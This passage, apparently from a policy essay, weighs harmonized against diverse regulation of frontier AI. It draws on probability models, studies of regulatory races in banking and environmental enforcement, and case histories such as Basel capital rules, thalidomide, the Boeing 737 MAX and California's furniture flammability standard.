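Policy experiments matter because rules can be wrong. Suppose each safety rule has a 0.2 probability of letting through a dangerous model. If five jurisdictions share one rule, it fails in all of them with probability 0.2. If each jurisdiction writes its own rule and the rules fail independently, all five fail with probability 0.2^5, or 0.00032, but at least one fails with probability 1 - 0.8^5, or about 0.67.

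So diversity makes it very unlikely that the rules fail in every jurisdiction, but very likely that they fail in at least one. On average, one jurisdiction in five has a failed rule under either diversity or harmonization. Which is safer depends on how harm adds up across jurisdictions. The table shows this for a failure that does one unit of harm to each affected jurisdiction.

| How harm adds up | Expected harm, one shared rule | Expected harm, five independent rules |
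|---|---|---|
| Each failed rule harms only its own jurisdiction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus an extra cost of 10 if all five fail together | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| One failure anywhere harms all five jurisdictions | 1.00 | 3.36 |

When harm is purely local, diversity has no advantage on average. It is better only if simultaneous failures are worse than separate ones, and there are good reasons to think they often are. A jurisdiction whose rule has failed can get help from neighbors whose rules have not, and can copy a rule that works. When one failure harms everyone, diversity does much worse, because the weakest of the five rules determines how safe every jurisdiction is. A shared rule is then better unless it is more than 67 percent likely to be mistaken.

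Frontier AI could fit any of these rows, depending on the rule. A badly designed label for synthetic images mostly harms the people who see it, but catastrophic harm can cross borders. The argument for a common rule is therefore much stronger for the few requirements that prevent catastrophes than for AI rules in general.

The table also assumes that a dangerous model gets out if just one jurisdiction is lax. If a developer instead builds a single model for the world and releases it nowhere until it satisfies all five rules, a dangerous model gets out only if all five miss it, which has a probability of 0.00032. This is a strong argument for diversity, but only if the developer waits for the strictest regulator. A developer willing to release first where the rules are weakest, or to use the model only inside its own company, has to satisfy only one rule.

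These figures assume that the five rules are independent, and copying removes that independence. If four jurisdictions copy the fifth, the probability that all five rules fail is 0.2, the same as for a single rule. If two jurisdictions write original rules and the other three each copy one of them, all five fail with probability 0.04 and at least one fails with probability 0.36. Even a 10 percent chance that all five rules rest on the same idea, right or wrong, raises the probability of total failure to about 0.02 if the rules are otherwise independent. That is more than 60 times the figure for full independence.

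Regulators can share errors without copying each other's text, since they may rely on the same few experts or on tests that the developers themselves designed. Three state laws that define a frontier model by the same computing threshold count as one rule on that point. Protection against shared error also conflicts with the argument about learning. Copying is how one state's success becomes useful to others, so the more effectively jurisdictions learn from each other, the less of that protection they keep.

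### A weak rule can be worse than none

The calculation treats a mistaken rule as one that fails to stop a danger, but a rule can also make matters worse. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a general-purpose AI developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's model, for example for hospitals. The developer invests in safety first, and the specialist can then add more. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share, and the cost of improving safety rises with the square of the improvement.

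In their simplest example, the product has a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the companies split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and makes a profit of about 0.19. If a regulator then requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must make up the difference to stay in business. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls almost to zero, and the product is slightly less safe than before.

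Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In the version of the model where safety is the only thing the companies invest in, some floor below the unregulated level will backfire whenever the requirement falls on the specialist alone and both companies get a share of the revenue. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire. Floors on both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have preferred this outcome from the start, but without a rule neither could trust the other to pay for its part.

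The result implies that an international standard weak enough for every government to sign, and applied only to the businesses using AI, could give model developers a reason to do less. This undermines a common defense of weak standards, that they at least do no harm. The three US state laws apply to frontier developers, so they avoid this problem. An important limit of the model is that it treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. A hospital software company can add checks to a diagnosis tool, but it probably can't remove an AI model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen. Where specialists can't make up for what the developer leaves out, a rule on specialists alone would be a poor choice even if it didn't weaken the developer's incentives.

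### Why a mistaken rule can last

A mistake matters less if governments correct it quickly. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, explains why that may not happen, though he writes about technologies rather than laws. He models people choosing between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Early chance events can give one technology a lead, which attracts more adopters, and the market can lock in to a technology that is not the best available. Ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to undo this. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, describes a related effect in railways, which gain more from a particular track width when more of the lines they connect to use it.

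Safety rules can also have increasing returns. As more jurisdictions adopt a rule, more auditors know how to check it and more companies have built their procedures around it. Suppose rule A is worth 5 to a jurisdiction and rule B is worth 6, and each is worth 1 more for every other jurisdiction that uses it. If two jurisdictions adopt A before anyone has thought of B, the third gets 7 from A and 6 from B, so it chooses A. The fourth and fifth have even more reason to choose A. With all five using A, each gets 9. A jurisdiction that switched to B alone would get 6, although each would get 10 if all five switched together. Expectations can make this worse, as Arthur notes for technologies. If everyone expects A to become the standard, even the first adopters have a reason to choose it.

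In this example, five independent governments locked themselves into rule A by each making a sensible choice, without a central authority imposing it. Regulatory diversity therefore does not reliably prevent lock-in. A central authority could help by moving all five jurisdictions to rule B at once, but it might not look for rule B because no jurisdictions would be trying alternatives.

Callander and Harstad make a similar point about their tournament. They argue that experimentation mostly stops once a central government has taken over an issue, which is fine in a stable world but harmful in a changing one. They conjecture that the central government will then hand the issue back to the states to restart the search, as they think the US government did with welfare policy in the 1990s, when it seemed to have run out of ideas. This single example is weak evidence for a general pattern. The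 handover also depended on the central government recognizing that its own policy was failing, which is harder when the policy exists to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

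## Statistical studies of regulatory races outside AI

*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveys research on labor law, environmental protection, corporate governance, and banking and finance. It sets two conditions for a race between governments. Firms must move across borders because rules cost more in one place than in another, and governments must shape their rules to influence those moves. The survey finds that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. Much more often, rules differ because political pressures differ from place to place, which produces a patchwork resembling the one Tiebout described. Where rules did converge, the usual cause was deliberate harmonization or imitation.

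The survey grew out of a question Lamoreaux asked at a 2008 conference. Barney Frank, a congressman who later helped draft the Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation, had described how effectively businesses resisted new rules by claiming that the cost would force them to move. Lamoreaux, in *Antitrust Regulation*, recalls asking whether Congress had any way to assess such threats. Frank replied that lawmakers needed scholars' help with that. Lamoreaux was surprised to find so few cases of arbitrage and racing in the research. Even the most cited example, the competition New Jersey set off in 1889 to attract companies with permissive corporate charters, turned out to be overstated. Antitrust enforcement also varied with local politics. A few northeastern states, where big business was strong, gave up enforcement by the early twentieth century, while plains states, where farmers had more influence,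 enforced the law more actively.

### Banks and lighter rules

The best evidence that firms move activity toward lighter rules comes from banking. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tracked the loans and investments that banks from 26 countries held in 120 others between 1996 and 2007, and compared the yearly growth of these holdings with surveys of bank regulation in each country. Other things being equal, holdings in the country with the fewest limits on banks' activities grew 2.25 percentage points a year faster than in the country with the most.

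That effect is large compared with average growth of 2.89 percent a year. If the gap lasted ten years, two countries that started with equal foreign bank holdings would end about 25 percent apart. However, this compares the two extremes of the sample, and most pairs of countries differ much less. Growth also varied a great deal for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 11.32 points.

The causation behind this correlation could run the other way, because a government might change its bank rules in response to an inflow of foreign money. To address this, Houston and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between countries and for growth opportunities, and checked whether changes in rules were associated with changes in flows. They also used instrumental variables, which are factors that should affect bank flows only by affecting regulation. These included latitude, ethnic diversity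 and income inequality, and gave somewhat larger estimated effects. The instruments are debatable, since inequality could easily put off foreign lenders without changing any bank rule. The agreement between the methods is more persuasive than any one of them.

Banks also choose where to set up abroad partly based on regulation. Houston and colleagues found that, among 301 large banks, those from strictly regulated countries were more likely to have a branch or subsidiary in a country with lighter regulation. *Foreign Investment Regulatory Arbitrage and the Risk of US Banking Organizations* explains that a subsidiary is a separate company under the host country's rules, whereas a foreign branch stays under the home country's. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, Karolyi and Taboada (2015) found a similar pattern in 916 cross-border takeovers, with buyers tending to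 come from countries with stronger regulation than their targets' countries.

Such moves are not necessarily harmful. *Government regulation and cross border bank acquisitions* (2013) describes a benign possibility, in which costly rules at home keep a bank from making profitable investments, so it makes them abroad. A study of where money goes can't easily distinguish this from a bank escaping a rule that prevented a crisis.

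Light regulation also did not attract much money by itself. The effect was stronger in developed countries and in countries that protected property and creditors well. In a version of the analysis limited to the receiving countries, going from the strictest activity limits to the loosest added 2.61 points to annual growth, while a one-standard-deviation improvement in creditors' legal rights added about 6 points. This fits Radaelli's suggestion that arbitrage may be easier between fairly similar systems than between very different ones.

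### Taking risks abroad without moving

A company can also take more risk abroad without moving its headquarters. *When the cat's away the mice will play* (Ongena, Popov and Udell, 2013) tests for this in 16 countries of central and eastern Europe, using data on 155 banks and 9,613 firms. Foreign banks, mostly from western Europe, controlled around 80 percent of the region's banking assets by 2008.

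The study compares towns within the same country. In the Czech Republic, for example, the main bank in one town may belong to KBC of Belgium and in another to Erste of Austria. Czech rules apply in both towns, so a difference in lending may reflect the difference between Belgian and Austrian rules. Firms without audited accounts are harder for lenders to judge. In an earlier draft, Ongena, Popov and Udell (2011) estimated that these firms were 6.9 percent less likely to be refused a loan if their local banks' home countries set tight limits on bank activities (the 75th percentile of the sample) than if they set loose ones (the 25th percentile). Audited firms saw no such difference. Ongena and colleagues interpret this as a sign that banks went abroad for risks they could not take at home.

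The data did not show which bank had refused which firm, so the study matched firms to the banks in their town. Stricter rules at home did not consistently lead to riskier lending abroad. Banks from countries that restricted competition lent more cautiously abroad. Higher capital requirements, which make banks fund themselves with more of their owners' money, led to looser lending abroad mainly where supervision at home was weak. That result was statistically significant in only one of the draft's main comparisons. Ongena and colleagues suggest as one explanation that any policy that cuts a bank's profits at home, including one that increases competition, gives it a reason to seek riskier returns elsewhere.

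If AI developers behave similarly, a country with strict rules could keep its laboratories while some of the danger moves abroad. A developer might keep its researchers in California and first release its riskiest products somewhere with fewer rules. This would not show up in counts of companies that relocate. The banking results suggest that good supervision at home can help, but the supervisor would have to look at what a developer does in every country.

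### Whether governments respond

The banking studies establish that firms respond to rules, but a race also requires governments to change their rules in response. Houston and colleagues warn that their results may point to a race to the bottom, but most countries in their data tightened their limits on bank activities between 1999 and 2006. Schneiberg and Bartley (2008) similarly conclude in their research review, *Organizations, Regulation, and Economic Behavior*, that globalization has often gone together with more regulation. Neither finding rules out that competition led governments to tighten their rules less than they otherwise would have.

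Research on US environmental enforcement tests the government side more directly. States enforce many federal pollution laws, and they can vary how vigorously they do it. Suppose a state inspects each factory four times a year. If a rival state inspects only twice, the race theory predicts that the first state will cut back. If the rival inspects six times, the first state is already the more attractive location and has no reason to change. A race should therefore lead states to follow laxer rivals down but not stricter ones up. If states respond in both directions, they may just be learning from each other.

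Konisky's *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007) looked for this pattern in state enforcement of air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to the states they competed with for investment, but not mainly in one direction. Konisky's doctoral thesis, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement* (2007), found that some states weakened enforcement under competition and others strengthened it. A related paper by Konisky found that the states most exposed to competition were no more likely to race than others, though there was modest evidence that states with smaller economies responded more.

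A newer study by Konisky and Woods, *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, did find the lopsided pattern in 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because they cover different periods and only some of the same rules. But the newer one weakens the 2016 survey's conclusion that races are rare, at least for environmental enforcement. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* reports a survey in which state regulators were sensitive to how their decisions affect industry, which also makes a race plausible.

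These states were enforcing federal law, so they were competing under a common standard. As in the two-jurisdiction example in the section on models, a government that signs a common minimum can still gain by failing to enforce it. If each government enforces an AI rule on its own developers, much of the race could therefore continue even after governments agree on the rule's text.

Regulatory competition is harder to study when it prevents laws from being passed than when it weakens enforcement. Swire gives the example of child labor in the early twentieth century. Northern states held back from stricter laws for fear that factories would move to the South, where child labor was still legal. The eventual solution was a federal minimum, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941. Because the threat of relocation can work without any factory moving or any state repealing a law, data on relocations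 and legal changes would show very little. The same is true of the threats that Frank described.

### Revesz and Swire on what the evidence would prove

Even if the newer environmental study is right that states relax enforcement to compete, Richard Revesz, who attacked the race thesis in a 1992 law review article, would not regard that as a failure. He expected competition to make rules laxer but, for the reasons given earlier, thought the result would usually be efficient. He also argued that pollution crosses state lines less than people assume, and that these spillovers do not explain how federal standards work or where they apply.

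Swire replies that much of the failure need not come from a prisoner's dilemma between states, because the measurement and lobbying problems described earlier could arise in a state with no rivals. He adds that environmental law involves interests with no market price, such as those of future generations, so it is unclear what result would be efficient.

The enforcement studies can't settle this dispute. They measure how states react to one another, so they would miss a state that underprotects its residents for purely domestic reasons. When they find a race, they don't measure whether the lost enforcement was worth more than the investment it attracted.

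Corporate law offers some support for the optimistic view. Eldar and Magnolfi (2020), in *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, studied where US firms incorporated between 1995 and 2013. Most firms disliked laws that shield managers from takeovers or liability, and Delaware, the leading state for incorporation, would have lost significant business if it had adopted them. A plausible reason is that investors pay less for shares in companies with protected managers. AI developers face similar pressure when customers can see and value safety, as a hospital might when it buys a diagnosis tool. They face much less pressure to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt people who are neither customers nor shareholders. For that kind of harm, Swire's argument seems much stronger, and Revesz's doubts about spillovers are weak.

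### Convergence on middling rules

Competition might also leave rules somewhere in between. Magnuson (2020), in *The Race to the Middle*, argues that states often have good reasons to fit in with each other, and that both sides of the debate are wrong to assume they try to stand out. A state that copies an established law already knows something about its benefits and risks. Companies like familiar rules, and laws are more useful when they work together across state lines. A state with mainstream rules also gives the federal government less reason to step in.

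All four reasons apply to the American AI laws, and New York and Illinois largely followed California. Magnuson's article is a legal argument and does not measure how often states converge, but it is consistent with Carruthers and Lamoreaux's finding that imitation is a common cause of convergence.

Magnuson regards this as partly reassuring, because it limits both reckless deregulation and excessive rules. The drawbacks are that a mediocre but popular law can displace a better one, states experiment less, and people and companies gain less by moving between states. Even if all fifty states are free to write their own AI laws, they may end up with minor variations on the same law. They would then have little protection against all making the same mistake, and would still lack the legal certainty of a single standard.

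### How far the results carry over to AI

Factories and banks differ from AI developers in ways that affect both parts of a race. The table separates training a model from providing access to it because one is much easier to move than the other.

| | Factories | Bank lending | Training a frontier model | Access to a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How easily it moves | Slowly, since a company must build or buy a new plant | Quickly, through loans or a foreign subsidiary | Between training runs, if the new location has enough chips and electricity | Almost at once, over the internet |
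| Number of firms | Very many | Hundreds of large banks | A few | A few developers, and many companies that build on their models |
| Where harm falls | Often nearby, though some pollution travels | At home and abroad, because financial systems are connected | Potentially anywhere | Potentially anywhere |

Banking looks like a closer comparison to AI than pollution does. Banks and AI developers both run international groups that can shift activity between countries without closing a plant. In both industries, the worst outcomes are rare but can spread far beyond the country whose rules allowed them. Outsiders also struggle to see how much risk a firm is taking until something goes wrong, whereas regulators can measure a smokestack's emissions. The findings of Houston, Ongena and their colleagues are therefore probably better evidence than the pollution studies about whether AI firms will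 exploit differences in rules. The pollution studies are still the better evidence on how governments respond, because the banking studies barely test this.

Foreign banks did not rush to countries that offered light rules and unreliable courts. This suggests that a poor country with no AI law is unlikely to become a haven for training, because a developer also needs a great deal of electricity, advanced chips, skilled engineers and secure buildings. Arbitrage is most likely, and competition would be more serious, between US states or between rich countries that already have most of these things. Once a model is trained, however, people can use it over the internet from a country that has none of them.

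In other respects, banking is a poor comparison for AI. A bank that lends a dollar in Poland can't lend the same dollar in Portugal, but a developer can offer the same model in both countries. Looser rules in one country therefore don't necessarily draw a model away from another, so the stricter government has less reason to relax its own. But a developer can also release a dangerous model in lax jurisdictions without giving up the strict ones. A bank that escapes its home regulator may also lose deposit insurance and access to emergency loans from the central bank, whereas AI developers have no equivalent safety net to lose.

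The small number of frontier AI developers is probably the biggest problem. Houston and colleagues could estimate an average effect from about 14,000 yearly observations of country pairs, in which no single bank's decision mattered much. With only a few developers, an average is a poor guide to what any of them will do, and one decision to move a training program could matter more than all the rest. Each developer is also important enough to negotiate with a government directly, so its threat to leave carries more weight than a threat from one bank among hundreds, whether or not it intends to go.

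## Case histories from banking, medicines, aviation and fire safety

With a case history, we can trace a single rule from its adoption to its consequences, which we cannot do with averages across thousands of banks or factories. However, people mostly remember cases that ended in disaster or unusual success, so the cases below can show how a shared rule fails, or how a dissenting regulator limits the harm, but not how often either happens.

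### How capital rules drew banks to the same assets

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank regulators, agreed on the first international capital standards in 1988. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners. It absorbs losses, but it is expensive, so banks prefer activities that require little of it.

Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, shows how the standards influenced what banks bought. Before the 2008 crisis, a bank needed capital worth 8 percent of its assets, after weighting each asset by its assumed risk. A $1,000 loan to a business had a weight of 100 percent, so it required $80 of capital. A $1,000 mortgage had a weight of 50 percent and required $40. But $1,000 of securities backed by a pool of mortgages required only $16 if a rating agency had graded them as safe. A bank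 could therefore hold $2,500 of these securities with the same $40 of capital that a $1,000 mortgage required.

Mortgages got a low weight partly because some governments wanted to encourage home ownership. The low weight was also reasonable in the 1980s, when mortgages mostly went to people with good credit. By the mid-2000s, lenders were also making subprime mortgages to people with poor credit, who could repay only if house prices rose and they could refinance. Rating agencies gave securities backed by these loans the same grades as those backed by the earlier, safer mortgages. A bank could then earn a higher return on a riskier asset without holding more capital.

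Banks could reduce their capital further by using a conduit, a separate legal entity that buys long-term assets with short-term borrowing. *Do Global Banks Spread Global Imbalances?* (Acharya and Schnabl, 2010) describes one called Ormond Quay. The German regional bank Sachsen Landesbank managed it. In July 2007 the conduit held $11.4 billion of securities, more than half of them backed by residential mortgages, and had only about $36 million of equity. It borrowed the rest by selling commercial paper, a form of debt that conduits typically had to repay or renew within 30 days. Sachsen guaranteed to repay the lenders if the conduit could not.

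Romano uses Acharya and Schnabl's data to show how far this practice had spread. Conduits had about $1.2 trillion of commercial paper outstanding in January 2007. Commercial banks sponsored $714 billion of the paper issued in dollars, and non-U.S. banks sponsored $412 billion of that.

In August 2007, lenders lost confidence in the assets and stopped renewing the commercial paper. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, found that only 2.5 percent of it defaulted, because the banks honored their guarantees. They estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion. Sachsen and another German bank, IKB, were the first to need a government bailout.

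### Whether harmonization enlarged the crisis

Romano argues that a crisis which might have stayed largely among US banks became global because the Basel rules gave banks everywhere the same reason to hold the same assets. This is the shared error described in the section on policy experiments. Her main evidence is that banks held more mortgage-backed securities on average, and had more concentrated holdings, than insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, which the Basel rules did not cover. Also, the large firms that failed outside the United States were banks covered by the Basel rules.

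The evidence on conduits complicates this argument, because national rules differed. Most conduits relied on a "liquidity guarantee", under which the bank had to repay lenders unless the conduit's assets were already in default. In practice, this protected lenders almost as well as an unconditional guarantee, but most regulators required much less capital for it. The table, based on Acharya and Schnabl's account, shows how much capital a bank needed to guarantee $1,000 of business loans in a conduit. If the bank held the loans itself, it needed $80.

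| Country | Capital required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None until 2004, then $8 | Banks sponsored $305 billion of commercial paper by January 2007 |
| Germany | None until banks adopted new Basel rules in 2006 and 2007, then $16 under the standard method | Banks sponsored $205 billion |
| United Kingdom | None until most banks adopted the new Basel rules in 2007, then $16 under the standard method | Banks sponsored $158 billion |
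| Canada | From 2004, a charge on ordinary guarantees, but none on guarantees that paid only in a general market disruption | Most conduits switched to the second kind, and some defaulted in the crisis |
| Spain | $80 | Banks sponsored none, apart from a British subsidiary of Santander |

The Spanish regulator was reportedly worried about a housing boom at home and wanted to stop banks from adding to their exposure through conduits. This supports Romano's view that a country can protect itself by departing from the usual rule. But Spain did so while following the Basel standards, so the standards did not force other countries to leave the gap open. On this point they set a minimum, and most regulators chose to stay at or near it. Romano concedes that US regulators could also have raised their requirements without waiting for an international agreement. She thinks they held back partly because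 politicians of both parties wanted more people to own homes.

The timing also weakens her argument. A revised accord, Basel II, formally tied capital requirements to credit ratings, but British and German banks adopted it only in 2006 and 2007, when the commercial paper market was near its peak. The United States had not finished adopting it when the crisis began, and had already written its own rule that let banks rely on ratings. Basel II therefore can't explain most of the buildup. The 1988 accord is a more plausible cause, because it already favored mortgages and allowed regulators to require no capital for liquidity guarantees.

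Banks may also become alike without pressure from regulators. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, point out that a government is more likely to rescue banks that fail together, and that a manager who loses money when everyone else does is unlikely to be fired. Romano accepts that banks follow each other, but argues that a common rule determines which assets they converge on. That is a reasonable reply, although it implies that harmonization strengthened an existing tendency to herd.

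Countries can share a rule without pushing companies into similar behavior. Romano points out that a simple limit on borrowing, applied equally to every asset, would not favor mortgages over business loans. Goodhart and Wagner suggest higher capital requirements for banks whose profits or share prices move closely with the rest of the industry. Even if every country adopted that rule, banks would still have a reason to differ. Similarly, if an AI standard leads every developer to use the same safeguards and tests, they could all miss the same danger, even if each country enforces its own law.

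### What regulators could not know, and how slowly they could change course

Romano's case for diversity also rests on three kinds of uncertainty, which would matter even if her account of 2008 were wrong. The first is how to measure systemic risk, the danger that trouble in the financial system will badly damage the wider economy. One survey found ten definitions of systemic risk and 31 ways to measure it. The second is "dynamic uncertainty", which arises because companies respond to rules in ways that nobody can predict. Romano contrasts earthquakes with terrorism. A building code does not change the chance of an earthquake, but a ban on carrying box cutters onto planes leads attackers to look for another method. The third is "radical uncertainty", which means that regulators can't list all the future states of the financial system and so can't assign probabilities to them.

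All three apply to frontier AI. There is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, developers can adapt their models to whatever test a regulator chooses, and some of the dangers may come from abilities that no model has yet shown. These are good reasons to avoid fixing one detailed test for everyone, but weaker reasons to avoid common rules altogether, because a country that writes its own test faces the same uncertainty.

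A shared rule is less risky if governments can revise it quickly, but Basel's members could not. Levinson (2010) reports in *Faulty Basel* that the Committee began work on Basel II in 1998 and approved it in 2004. The Committee works by consensus, and its membership had grown from 12 countries in the 1970s to 27 by 2010, each with its own banks to protect. Romano illustrates how this affects the rules with the definition of the best kind of capital. It includes assets that absorb losses less reliably than shareholders' money, such as deferred tax assets, which matter to Japanese banks, and rights to collect mortgage payments, which matter to American ones. The Committee limited these assets when it tightened the definition after the crisis, but did not remove them. The revised rules, known as Basel III, also required more capital but continued to favor mortgages.

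Levinson adds that governments sometimes put off their own reforms while they waited for an international agreement. Romano's remedy, first set out in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, is for other members to review and monitor a country's departures from the Basel rules.

### The case for Basel and other explanations of the crisis

The Basel standards began as a solution to the kind of race described in the section on competition between jurisdictions. After Mexico defaulted on its debts in the early 1980s, members of the US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that they would lose business to Japanese rivals, which could lend cheaply because Japan let them hold very little capital. Congress then directed the government to seek a common standard. Levinson recounts that negotiations stalled until Britain and the United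 States made their own agreement in 1986. Japan joined because it feared the two countries would design rules that hurt its banks, and the other members of the Committee then accepted a somewhat weaker version.

Levinson criticizes financial harmonization, but he credits three decades of cooperation with real achievements. Banks everywhere held more capital in 2010 than in the 1970s, and regulators had pushed them to complete transactions faster, which reduces the damage when a bank fails partway through a payment. In its *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards* (2022), the Basel Committee found that the reforms made after 2008 were an important cause of banks' greater resilience, though only partly responsible for it. It saw no considerable evidence that the reforms had hurt lending, but acknowledged that they had made regulation more complex. The Committee was evaluating its own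 work, and resilience would probably have improved to some extent after the crisis even without the reforms.

Harmonization plays little part in some other explanations of the crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Conclusions*, from the official US investigation, describe the crisis as avoidable and blame widespread failures of regulation, poor corporate governance, and excessive borrowing and risk-taking. Four commissioners dissented, three of them in a joint statement, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, 2011). It starts from a credit bubble in both the United States and Europe, which it attributes to cheap money from abroad and investors' growing willingness to take risks. Its ten essential causes include mistaken credit ratings, too little capital and too much short-term borrowing.

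Hennessey and colleagues make two points that bear on Romano's argument. Large financial firms failed in Iceland, Spain, Germany and Britain, under different systems of regulation and supervision, so regulatory diversity of that kind did not contain the damage. They also put more weight on inadequate international capital and liquidity standards as a cause. Liquidity means having enough cash to pay debts as they fall due, and Basel II set no minimum. On this account, the common rules required too little, and the remedy might be better common rules.

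Strong evidence shows that capital rules influenced how banks took risks. Acharya and colleagues found that banks with less capital used conduits more, and that the market stopped growing when US regulators considered tightening the rules and grew again after they decided not to. It is much harder to show that separate national rules would have made the crisis smaller, because most countries that were free to regulate conduits more strictly chose not to.

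### Thalidomide

Thalidomide is the best-known example of one regulator avoiding a mistake that others made. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries later gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, most visibly missing or shortened limbs. Most estimates put the number of affected children at about 10,000 or more, and many of them died soon after birth.

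A US company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. US law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to object, after which the company could sell the drug. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* that linked the drug to nerve damage, and asked whether it could also harm a fetus. By November 1961 doctors had connected it to birth defects, and its developer, Grünenthal, withdrew it in West Germany. The US application was still pending, and the company dropped it in March 1962. The FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States. The company had given doctors samples for testing, and some women had obtained the drug abroad.

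If the United States had been required to accept another country's decision, many more American children would have been harmed. The case is therefore a strong argument against a ceiling or automatic mutual recognition, but a weaker one for diversity in general. West Germany and Britain did not yet require companies to prove to a government agency that a new drug was safe, so the main contrast is between a country that reviewed drugs before sale and countries that did not. A common minimum at the US level would probably have protected more people than diversity did. Some of Kelsey's evidence also came from patients in Britain, who had taken the drug because their government had not stopped it.

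Having a separate regulator was not enough to protect Canada, which reviewed the drug, allowed its sale in 1961, and did not withdraw it until March 1962, about three months after West Germany and Britain. Kelsey's skill and persistence may explain the American result as much as the law does. A regulator that delays every drug will also delay useful ones, and a case that people remember because the drug was dangerous is no guide to how much harm those delays cause.

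### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely heavily on mutual recognition. The country where a manufacturer is based certifies a new aircraft, and other countries usually accept most of that work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and regulators elsewhere, including the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, relied largely on the FAA's review in approving it.

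The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. On 29 October 2018, faulty sensor data activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the sea off Indonesia and killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, faulty sensor data activated it on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157.

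China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and Indonesia followed the same day. Britain, Australia, Singapore and the EU acted on 12 March. That day the FAA said it had found no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, a few hours after Canada did, and cited satellite data and evidence from the crash site that suggested a link between the two accidents.

The episode shows that regulators who rely on each other's certificates can keep the power to act alone. The quick groundings may have put pressure on the FAA, although the new evidence alone could explain its decision. But independent regulators failed to catch the problem in the more important period, the four months between the crashes, when every country let the aircraft keep flying. An FAA analysis from December 2018 had estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its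 lifetime. The analysis became public only a year later, at a congressional hearing.

More reviews before 2017 might not have helped much. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Other regulators who relied on the same information would probably have made the same mistake as the FAA, and AI regulators could do likewise if they all relied on developers' own tests. Grounding also works only because regulators can still reach the aircraft. A government can order a developer to stop offering a model over the internet, but once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall all the copies.

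After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, other regulators relied less on the FAA. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly in November 2020, but the European agency did its own review and waited until January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Some of the delay in China may have been unnecessary, since the aircraft had been flying elsewhere for two years.

### California's furniture standard

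A mistaken rule can spread widely even if no other government adopts it. In 1975 California began enforcing Technical Bulletin 117, which required the foam in upholstered furniture to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers usually met the standard by adding flame-retardant chemicals, which could make up several percent of the foam's weight.

The standard applied only to furniture sold in California, but many manufacturers found it easier to make one version for the whole country. When the chemist Heather Stapleton and her colleagues tested foam from 102 couches bought in the United States between 1985 and 2010, they found flame retardants in 85 percent of them. The chemicals escape into household dust, which people swallow, especially small children. Researchers have linked some of these chemicals to hormone disruption and effects on brain development. Manufacturers phased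 out the most widely used mixture, pentaBDE, around 2005, but often replaced it with other retardants that also raised health concerns.

The benefit was doubtful, because in a real fire the fabric usually ignites first and exposes the foam to a much larger flame than the one in the test. California revised the standard in 2013. The new version tests whether furniture resists smoldering, for example from a dropped cigarette, and manufacturers can meet it without flame retardants. Congress later made it the national standard, which took effect in June 2021.

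This was a case of the Brussels effect spreading a bad rule. Other states could still set their own rules, but their residents got the chemicals anyway, so formal diversity gave them little protection from California's error. The rule lasted 38 years, partly because chemical manufacturers lobbied to keep it. Its effect was also hard to judge from fire statistics, because smoking declined and smoke alarms became common over the same period. The chemicals also spread because Britain adopted its own open-flame rules for furniture in 1988 and manufacturers used similar chemicals in electronics.

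The correction spread much as the mistake had. Once California changed its test, manufacturers could stop adding the chemicals to furniture sold anywhere in the country, without other states having to act. If frontier developers follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, as Crowell & Moring advise for incident reporting, a badly designed requirement in one state could also spread nationwide, and residents of other states would have no vote on changing it.

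### The Montreal Protocol

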